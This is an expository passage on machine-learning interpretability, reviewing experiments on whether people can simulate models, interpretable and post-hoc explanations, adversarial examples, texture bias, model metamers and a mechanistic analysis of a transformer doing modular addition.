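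The sixfold difference between unfamiliar concepts and extra length isn't all due to unfamiliarity. Participants could skip lines that didn't apply to their alien, but they had to work through every new concept to reach the answer, so part of the difference comes from the number of steps, which is another kind of size. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

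Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested the effect of the number of steps more directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand and analyzed the answers of 930. The models had two to five inputs, labeled only with letters, and the neural networks had a hidden layer of just three neurons. Participants filled in each intermediate result and answered yes or no. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could still see the earlier figures but had no boxes for a second calculation.

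| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural networks, the score after the change was too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. Some people spent more than half an hour on a single network. People took longer as the number of operations increased, and they struggled with models that needed more than about a hundred.

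The inputs had no meaning, so familiar concepts couldn't give one model an advantage. This makes the experiment better evidence about size than the apartment study. But only the neural networks needed that many operations, so Slack and colleagues couldn't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the difficulty. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose.

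Even Burrell's small digit recognizer needs far more than a hundred operations. In practice a computer would do the arithmetic, and a lender's website could rerun the model with an applicant's new income. The more serious problem is that people who had just worked through every step of a network still couldn't say what a small change would do.

### Are the parts of larger vision models harder to read?

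Researchers can test whether people understand the individual parts of a modern image network, though nobody can run the whole network by hand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The researchers selected 767 "units", each a neuron or a channel that applies the same calculation across the image.

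For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to say which of two new images activated it more strongly. If the first nine all contained wheels and the other nine didn't, a participant would choose a picture of a bicycle over one of a lake. The example images were either photographs or synthetic pictures that a computer had optimized to activate the unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

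With photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine models. Scores did not improve with model size or with the amount of training data, which ranged from one million to 400 million images. The newest designs scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The researchers found no sign that larger models were easier to interpret. They had thought they might be, because a network with more units has less need for superposition, the storage of several features in the same units.

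People also understood the units less well than the 80 percent score suggests. The two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme images for two models, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs and dropped almost to chance when they were synthetic. Someone who has learned that a unit responds to wheels may recognize the most wheel-like picture without knowing how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

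These results are evidence against the idea that a network's parts become less readable because the network is large, but they don't show that a large network is as easy to understand as a small one. GoogLeNet alone has about seven thousand units, and the researchers estimated that testing all of them would cost around $25,000. Even a complete set of correct labels would not explain how the units work together. The test also relies on each unit having its own meaning, but a network might represent a feature as a pattern across many units. The study also left out the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B.

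Later work has changed both the method and the ranking. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with people's results, so researchers can measure far more units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reported a flaw in the two-choice task. The researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for a model called ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, a newer design, because they could still see what did *not* activate the unit and rule out one answer. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer scored 80. Subtracting the new baselines from those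 scores puts the transformer about three points ahead.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The study covered six vision transformers and counted answers from 377 people. The researchers used features instead of individual neurons, and extracted them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose.

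On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the larger of two conventionally trained models scored 86 and the smaller scored 80.3. Four foundation models, trained for general use and similar in size to the larger one, scored between 71 and 79.7. Models of about the same size differed by as much as 15 points, and the smallest model was not the most readable. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

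Readability was strongly related to whether each feature responded to a small area of the image, but not to how well the models performed. It was also higher in models that matched people on which things are broadly alike. These results suggest that opacity comes more from a mismatch between human and machine perception than from model size, though six models is a small sample for a correlation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had earlier looked for a similar link between concentrated responses and readability among individual units and found none.

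### Models built to be simple

If people lose track of long calculations, developers can build models that need only short ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends such models for decisions with serious consequences and calls it a myth that accurate models must be complex. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

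Extra inputs also create more chances for error. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

Rudin adds that readable models can become *more* accurate because people can improve them. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on the same data. The researchers improved performance much more by interpreting the results and fixing the problems they found in the data.

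Recent evidence supports Rudin's view for data in tables with meaningful columns. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which adds up graphs as the pneumonia model did, with several less readable models. The boosting machine scored 0.8430, and four of the main alternatives, including a neural network, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It processed data on 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while one of the alternatives took more than nineteen minutes.

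Other results are less favorable to readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of sixteen drug-research tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate, though the loss from using a readable model was limited. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs, and that decision trees fall behind neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

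The disagreement comes mostly from considering different kinds of data. A lender with a table of incomes and missed payments has little excuse for using an opaque model without first trying a simple one. But a short rule about individual pixels can't recognize a husky in a photo. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

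Simple models also solve only part of the problem. People could easily predict the output of the two-input apartment formula, but that did not help them notice its mistakes. And a sparse model can still include the lender's rule about street numbers that end in 7.

### Shrinking a large model

Developers can also train a large model first and then make it smaller. Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The resulting models need less computation to run, but people may still be unable to follow them.

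Pruning cut the network in the previous section from a million weights to 50,000, but a person who took ten seconds per multiplication would still need almost six days to work out one prediction. A developer would have to delete 99.99 percent of the original weights to reach the hundred operations at which Slack and colleagues' participants began to struggle. Pruning also doesn't name the features that remain. OpenAI's readable circuits came from models that were already sparse during training.

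The value of distillation depends on the type of student. A smaller neural network may still have features that have no names. A short decision tree is readable, and if the lender uses it to make decisions, the tree shows exactly how those decisions are made. The lender then only has to consider how much accuracy it has lost. But if the lender keeps using the network and shows applicants the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may not match what the network does.

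### How a short explanation becomes unfaithful

Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way to know that it is wrong.

A simple explanation can match most of a network's decisions while citing a fact the network doesn't use. Suppose a lender's network calculates risk from twenty details of each applicant's payment history and refuses 500 of 1,000 applicants. The lender wants a one-line explanation, which has no room for twenty details, so a program searches the applicants' files for the single fact that best predicts the network's decisions. It finds that the network refused 450 of the 500 applicants who rent their homes but only 50 of the 500 who own them. The explanation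 "refuse renters" therefore matches 900 of the 1,000 decisions, or 90 percent, made up of 450 refused renters and 450 approved owners.

But the network has no input for renting. It refused most renters because the renters in this group had missed more payments. The explanation gives the wrong decision for 100 people and the wrong reason for all 1,000. If a refused renter buys a home, the lender will refuse her again. Listing all twenty details would give the real reasons but would be much harder to follow. Listing the three most important details might match fewer decisions than "refuse renters", but applicants would learn more from it about how the network works. Agreement with a model's outputs is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful.

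Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of the tool's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A weight on race in ProPublica's model therefore doesn't prove that COMPAS has one. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a tool can disadvantage a racial group without having race as an input.

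Explaining one prediction at a time, as LIME does, makes the approximation easier but can still leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of one photograph, marking the areas that mattered to a network's evaluation of the labels "Siberian husky" and "flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which areas the network used but not how it used them.

Another option is to train the model so that simple approximations fit it better. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) tested this with 60 people, who used explanations to complete a task. Participants took 8.00 steps on average with a model trained this way, compared with 11.45 with a normally trained one. This approach seems more promising than just shortening the explanation.

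### Can people predict a language model from its explanations?

A language model of any size can write a short explanation of its own answer. To test whether the explanation is useful, researchers check whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes such experiments with both people and language models as predictors.

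Using language models as predictors is cheaper. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used one to compare ways to explain answers to questions about a text. Among explanations based on the parts of the text that influenced the answer, quoting the most influential sentence helped the predictor most. When another language model rewrote the evidence in more fluent prose, the explanation helped very little.

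These results may not carry over to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict an answer without using the explanation it is supposed to be testing. If the question is about the capital of France, for instance, it can predict "Paris" without reading any explanation. A language model may also easily follow a long explanation that would overwhelm a person, as the eight apartment weights overwhelmed people.

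Researchers also use language models to analyze the insides of other networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, explains that automated analysis is based on the assumption that human labor is the bottleneck. If so, automation directly addresses the problem of size, and a program could label GoogLeNet's seven thousand units without human labelers. But if a unit responds to something people have no concept for, labeling it faster will not make the label more useful.

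## Experiments comparing human and machine perception

Psychologists have studied which categories people use when they look at things, and computer scientists have tested whether image networks rely on the same ones. If a network classifies photographs as well as a person does but relies on different categories, making the network smaller won't make those categories familiar to people.

### How people sort what they see

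In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people's categories reflect which properties occur together in the world. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, so someone who learns that an animal is a bird can predict many of its properties.

An object belongs to categories at several levels: a kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. Rosch and colleagues gave 200 students names from all three levels and asked them to list each thing's attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" had three such attributes, names like "chair" and "table" had nine on average, and names like "kitchen chair" had about ten. Moving from furniture to chair therefore adds much more information than moving from chair to kitchen chair. Rosch and colleagues call the middle level *basic*.

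Other tests supported the same level. When students described how they would use "a musical instrument", their descriptions had no body movements in common, but descriptions of using a guitar, a piano or a drum had about 17 in common on average. Chairs also have similar outlines, while pieces of furniture in general don't. When students named pictures, they nearly always used the basic name, such as "guitar". In one condition "musical instrument" would have been enough to identify the guitar, but students still gave basic names 532 times out of 539.

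Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, noticed that many of the listed attributes were parts. For common objects, parts made up 20 percent of the attributes at the most general level, 64 percent at the basic level and 60 percent at the most specific. The name of a part often describes both what it looks like and what it does. A handle is long, thin and the right size for a hand, and people use it for grasping. Someone who says "it's a screwdriver because it has a handle and a blade" gives a reason another person can check, as the clerks do when they argue about whether a 7 has a top stroke.

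The basic level varies with the person and the task. For plants and animals, the students' basic categories were "tree", "fish" and "bird" rather than "maple", "trout" and "eagle". Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert would have had more specific basic categories for fish. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (2009), subtitled "You Spot the Animal Faster than the Bird", challenges the view that people always recognize the basic category first.

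### Why training does not favor these categories

Image networks commonly learn from photographs that people have labeled. A label such as "cat" specifies the right answer but not which properties of the photograph the network should use to reach it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

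They make this precise for a task with two classes. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all images. The feature is *robustly useful* if this still holds after an opponent makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, such as changes too small for people to notice:

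E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second.

Suppose one feature measures the length of the snout. It is +1 for 90 percent of dogs and −1 for 90 percent of cats, and has the opposite sign for the rest, so the average of y · f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an invisible change can lower this score by only 0.1, to 0.7, the feature is robust. Another feature measures a faint pattern in the pixels and also scores 0.8, but an invisible change can lower its score by 2, to −1.2, so that it points to the wrong animal.

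A simple training loss for a classifier that adds up weighted features is

loss = −E[y · (b + sum of w × f(x))]

where b is a constant and each feature has its own weight w. With a weight of 1, the snout and the pattern each lower the loss by 0.8. The formula doesn't contain δ, so the pattern's fragility costs nothing.

An invisible change can have a large effect because an image contains many numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a feature adds half of them and subtracts the rest. Raising each added number by 1 and lowering each subtracted number by 1 increases the total by 3,072, but a person would see no difference. The number of inputs, which is one meaning of size, can therefore make this kind of mismatch worse even if the model has few parameters.

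Ilyas and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which each class forms a cloud of points. They prove that the weakness in this case comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose images of dogs typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. For the classifier, a step of 0.1 in the second direction is as significant as a step of 10 in the first, but the 0.1 step is a hundred times smaller when measured by the overall change in the pixels.

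An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered to mislead a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known one, a photograph of a panda that a network labeled a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after a change that people can't see.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are mere malfunctions or whether the invisible changes contain information about real photographs. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, chose a different label, such as "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network gave the photograph that label. They then put the altered photograph in a new training set, labelled "cat". A person would still see a mislabelled photograph of a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and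 tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in the other they relabeled each class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

| Training set | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
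|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. A person who learned from the set with the fixed rule would call every dog a cat and get every image wrong. The network got 43.7 percent right, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

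This version is stronger evidence because it uses a fixed rule. With random labels, the alterations might add a little visible information about the new label, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible features point to the wrong answer, so a network that used them would do worse.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If a model classifies a photograph as a dog because of a faint pattern, an explanation that highlights the ears is wrong, and one that highlights the pattern looks like noise. They therefore argue that developers can't wait until after training to work on explanation.

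This is convincing for explanations that rely on the naked eye, but people understand many things they can't see. A doctor can explain a diagnosis by citing a blood test because she knows what the test measures and why it matters. A non-robust feature could become meaningful in the same way if somebody found out what it measured, so whether it stays opaque depends partly on what kind of pattern it is.

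### Patterns, shortcuts and bugs

Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Preetum Nakkiran created altered images that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on these images with wrong labels did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such images *adversarial bugs* because they exploit a weakness in one specific set of weights.

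To separate bugs from features, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network they attacked, with different random starting weights. They compared the copies' average outputs for the original and altered images. If the outputs hardly differ, the alteration is a bug that affects only the attacked network. If they differ as much as the outputs for two ordinary photographs from the two classes, the alteration has changed a feature that all the networks use.

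The proportion of bugs depended on how much the attacker could change an image's color values, which range from 0 to 255. The table shows what share of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between classes.

| Largest change to any color value | Share of successful attacks that were close to pure bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
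| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Bugs were also easy to undo. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored images designed not to fool other networks, about 86 percent went back to their original label, while 95 percent of images from a standard attack kept the wrong one. So Ilyas and colleagues' account fits larger changes well, but we can learn little from many of the smallest ones about what networks in general perceive.

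Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that even the useful patterns are useful only for one kind of training. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods: ordinary training with labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to the features the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

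On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On another set of photographs, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, rather than real features.

They have shown that these features are less general than snouts and ears. But the features are unreal only if a real feature is defined as one that works for every training method. A classifier trained with labels still relies on them, so they can affect how it reads a patient's scan, even if a network trained to fill in missing patches wouldn't use them.

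The two papers also address whether developers could remove the mismatch by cleaning the data. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a network that resisted attacks. Li and colleagues found little resistance under stronger attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, a network trained this way classified only 2.0 percent of images correctly when an attacker could change each color value by 8, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on attacked images. They found that the weaker network had rebuilt non-robust features from the supposedly clean images. They argue that a dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network will use, because the features also depend on how the network processes its input.

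### Cats with elephant skin

People can easily see some of the features that networks prefer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four networks, designed between 2012 and 2015, on pictures made so that shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise to cut short further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

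The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks had recognized when shown them separately, so a network that answered "elephant" did not do so just because it couldn't recognize cats. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks chose it between 17.2 and 42.9 percent of the time (22.1 percent for ResNet-50).

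One reason for the difference is that texture is usually enough to classify an image. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, included the correct ImageNet label among its top five answers 70.0 percent of the time. Because a network can score this well without using shapes, training does little to make it learn them.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as clues. The patch network's score fell to 10.0 percent when they trained and tested it on these pictures. ResNet-50 classified images by shape 81 percent of the time when trained on these pictures from the start, compared with 22 percent when trained on the original photographs.

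The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, but one classifies mostly by shape and the other mostly by texture. A person who expects a network to see as people do will predict the first much better than the second. Because both versions are the same size, this difference comes from how closely each matches human perception rather than from model size.

Still, a preference for texture is a mild mismatch. People have words for fur, bark and elephant skin, and a network's strange answers make sense once they learn that it relies on texture. Selbst and Barocas would call this preference unintuitive rather than nonintuitive. The faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments are harder to understand because nobody has a name for them.

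### Images that only the network recognizes

Adversarial examples use differences that people don't notice to change a network's response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for differences that are obvious to people but don't affect the network's response.

Two different inputs are *metamers* for a system if it responds to them in the same way. The loan rule in the introduction has many metamers. For example, an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 gets a score of 0.5, and so does one with an income of 100 and a debt of 35.

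To make a metamer for an image network, Feather and colleagues recorded how one layer responded to a photograph. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, without changing the network, until that layer responded almost identically. Every later layer also responded almost identically, so the network gave both images the same label. People then viewed the metamers and assigned each to one of 16 categories. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognize an object, a metamer of a bird would still look like a bird to people.

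People could usually recognize metamers made from a network's early layers. They recognized fewer from later layers, and by the last layers they were close to guessing, although the networks recognized the metamers as easily as photographs. Many looked like noise. The same thing happened with two networks that recognize spoken words, where metamers from late layers sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier for people to recognize, so labels alone can't explain the difference between people and networks.

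Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained on the repainted photographs. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognize as those of standard networks. So a network can choose shapes over textures almost as often as people do and still classify an image that looks like noise to them as a bird. Agreement with people on one kind of picture is therefore poor evidence that a network perceives things as they do.

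These artificial images show that the network doesn't need most of what people see in a photograph, but they don't show which features it relies on when it classifies a real one. Ilyas and colleagues partly answered that question by testing networks on ordinary photographs.

### When people see what the machine sees

Other experiments make machine perception seem closer to human perception. Buckner describes a study in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labeled, and asked which labels a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can see that a cloud resembles a rabbit without believing it is one, while a network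 that must choose a label can't indicate the difference.

In another study that Buckner describes, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in a way that could also fool people who saw them only briefly. Viewers might mistake a cat for a dog, for example. Human vision may therefore be sensitive to some of the same patterns as machine vision.

Both results are evidence that networks and people have something in common, but neither removes the mismatch. Choosing a label from a short list is easier than understanding why a network chose it. If an image has yellow and black stripes and the choices are "school bus" and "penguin", a person can pick the bus without knowing why the network was so confident. Colin and colleagues' criticism of two-choice tests of neurons also applies here. A mistake made in a fraction of a second doesn't show which categories people reason with, because someone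 who can look at the altered cat for longer, or explain her answer to somebody else, can correct herself.

### Lens flares and the colors birds see

Buckner argues that useful but invisible features could be *artifacts*, which can help with prediction but come from the way a system processes its input. This differs from two earlier explanations. Researchers first assumed that adversarial examples exploit random noise that a network had memorized. Ilyas and colleagues' results then seemed to show that the examples exploit real patterns.

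A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact. It helps locate the sun, but the scene contained no bright ring, and the flare's appearance depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him visual migraines. While he lived there, the jagged shapes he saw during a migraine perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, although the shapes were not part of the forest.

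People may be unable to see a real pattern. Many birds have one more type of color-detecting cell than people do, so feathers that look dull to a person may contrast sharply for a bird choosing a mate. A scientist who dismissed those colors because people can't see them would misunderstand the mating display.

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman lies behind this. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far supports both "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green", yet people expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that other categories might still predict just as well or better, especially in fields such as protein folding that our ancestors never had to deal with.

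Buckner suggests several ways to tell artifacts from real patterns. Researchers can trace how a network's design produces a feature, as they did with the checkerboard marks in some computer-generated images. They can also look for the same feature with very different methods, or test whether changing the feature changes anything else.

Seen this way, Li and colleagues' four training methods are a test of the second kind, and non-robust features did badly on it. This is some evidence that many of them are artifacts of training with labels. Crawford and colleagues' copies are a weaker test, because networks with the same design and training could all produce the same artifact. Neither test is conclusive. A feature that only one training method detects could still be real, just as ultraviolet light can be present when only one of four instruments detects it.

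The answer also affects the remedy. A hospital would want to remove a scanner artifact even if it predicted disease. But removing a faint pattern that came from diseased tissue would make diagnosis worse, so doctors would do better to study the pattern until they could name it.

### Larger and newer models

*Error consistency* measures how far a person and a network agree, beyond chance, on which photographs they classify correctly. A network can become more accurate without raising it, so accuracy alone can't show whether networks are coming to see more as people do. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 percent of a set of photographs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 percent of the photographs and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 −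 0.68) = 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same photographs.

More training data did not solve the problem in Feather and colleagues' experiments. After five standard image networks, they tested five more trained on larger datasets, and people again had more trouble recognizing metamers from later layers. Three of the original five had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark that measures how well networks predict activity in the visual brain. So a network can predict brain activity relatively well and still discard most of what people see. The paper on *MAME*, a method that uses people's feedback to search for metamers, also cites many studies in which people and advanced networks behaved differently.

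Some evidence points the other way. In Colin and colleagues' study, the models with more readable features were those that matched people's judgments about which things are alike. Researchers call this match *representational alignment*. Model size did not explain the difference in readability.

Networks resemble one another in some ways. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their mislabeled-looking images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for a different network, as one would expect if they all pick up similar non-robust features. Li and colleagues found that the resemblance depends on the training method. Adversarial examples worked well across different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

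Experiments with metamers suggest that networks also differ in what they ignore. When people in Feather and colleagues' tests found one network's metamers hard to recognize, other networks usually did too. One network might classify a picture of noise as a bird when another recognizes nothing in it. The researchers conclude that each network has peculiarities its task doesn't require.

Many networks rely on non-robust features that people don't use, so agreement among networks is a poor guide to whether they agree with people. If a hospital checked one network's diagnosis against that of a second network trained in the same way, the two might agree because both relied on a pattern that people can't see.

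### Training networks to perceive more like people

The best-tested remedy is *adversarial training*. At each step, the training procedure looks for the small change that most increases the loss on an image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, with its correct label:

minimize E[highest loss for (x + δ, y)]

The formula now includes the possible change δ. In the earlier example, the snout still scores 0.7 under attack, while the faint pattern's score falls to −1.2, so a network that relies on the pattern has a higher loss. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change the color values about four times as much to alter an adversarially trained network's features as to alter a standard network's.

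This training also brought networks closer to human perception. In every variant that Feather and colleagues tried on image networks, people recognized the metamers better than those of standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognized metamers from late layers less well than photographs.

Resisting attacks doesn't seem to make a network's metamers recognizable, so the fact that a network is hard to fool is little evidence that people can understand it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Two other networks resisted attacks equally well, but people recognized the metamers of one much more easily. Crawford and colleagues found that a different training method, which favors solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, protected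 a network against bugs but left its features as easy to manipulate as before.

Adversarial training makes a network somewhat easier to understand, as well as more human in its behavior. If a layer's metamer looks like a bird, a person can see what the layer has kept. Ilyas and colleagues also prove, for their simplified case, that adversarial training can bring the changes that most affect a classifier closer to the direct line between the two classes. The areas highlighted in an explanation are then more likely to correspond to something visible. These improvements come from changes to the network itself. Feather and colleagues could also make a standard network's metamers more recognizable by forcing them to be smooth, but this improved only the pictures, and by less.

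The remedy may make a network less accurate, since it keeps the network from using some predictive patterns. It also doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so a person who recognizes each feature still has to work out how thousands of them combine. And it depends on changes that people can't perceive, which makes sense for images and sounds but not for a loan application, where anyone would notice a street number changing from 17 to 18. The rule that penalizes street numbers ending in 7 therefore counts as robust in this sense, even though it still makes no sense.

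Developers can also train a network directly on people's judgments of similarity. They might ask people which of three pictures, a dog, a wolf and a teapot, is the odd one out, and penalize the network if it places the dog closer to the teapot than to the wolf. Colin and colleagues' correlation gives some reason to expect this training to produce more readable features, but it doesn't show that changing which images a network treats as similar would change how readable its features are.

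A network's measure of similarity can also match people's judgments even when its individual numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, one for size and one for furriness. A large, smooth object is at (1, 0) and a small, furry one is at (0, 1), about 1.41 apart. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees moves these two to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), still about 1.41 apart. Rotation preserves every distance, so the match with people's similarity judgments is unchanged. But each number now mixes size with furriness, so a person looking at either one alone will have trouble saying what it measures.

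## Dissections of trained networks: what the learned features turn out to be

If a network stores size and furriness in rotated form, each of its two numbers mixes both properties. People have words for both, but they won't find either by reading the numbers one at a time. To see what a network has learned, researchers may first need a better way to describe its numbers. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and the activity of its neurons, which algorithm the network carries out. One of the field's best-known results helps to separate the effect of network size from that of the mismatch between human and machine perception, because the researchers' description of the network improved while its size stayed the same.

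### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined the inner workings of a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) that had learned to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the answer is 37.

Anyone can predict this network's output by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. Explaining how the network computes it is much harder. Judging by the sizes of its layers, the network has about 227,000 parameters. A person who worked through the network's calculation for a single sum would get the same answer, but at ten seconds per multiplication, the layer of 512 neurons and the output alone would take more than two weeks.

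Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the network made significant use of only five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The waves come from treating numbers as turns around a circle. At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Adding 113 makes exactly 14 full turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 land on the same point.

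The network represents each turn by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. If w is the turn per unit, the standard formulas for the sum of two angles give the point reached after both turns:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

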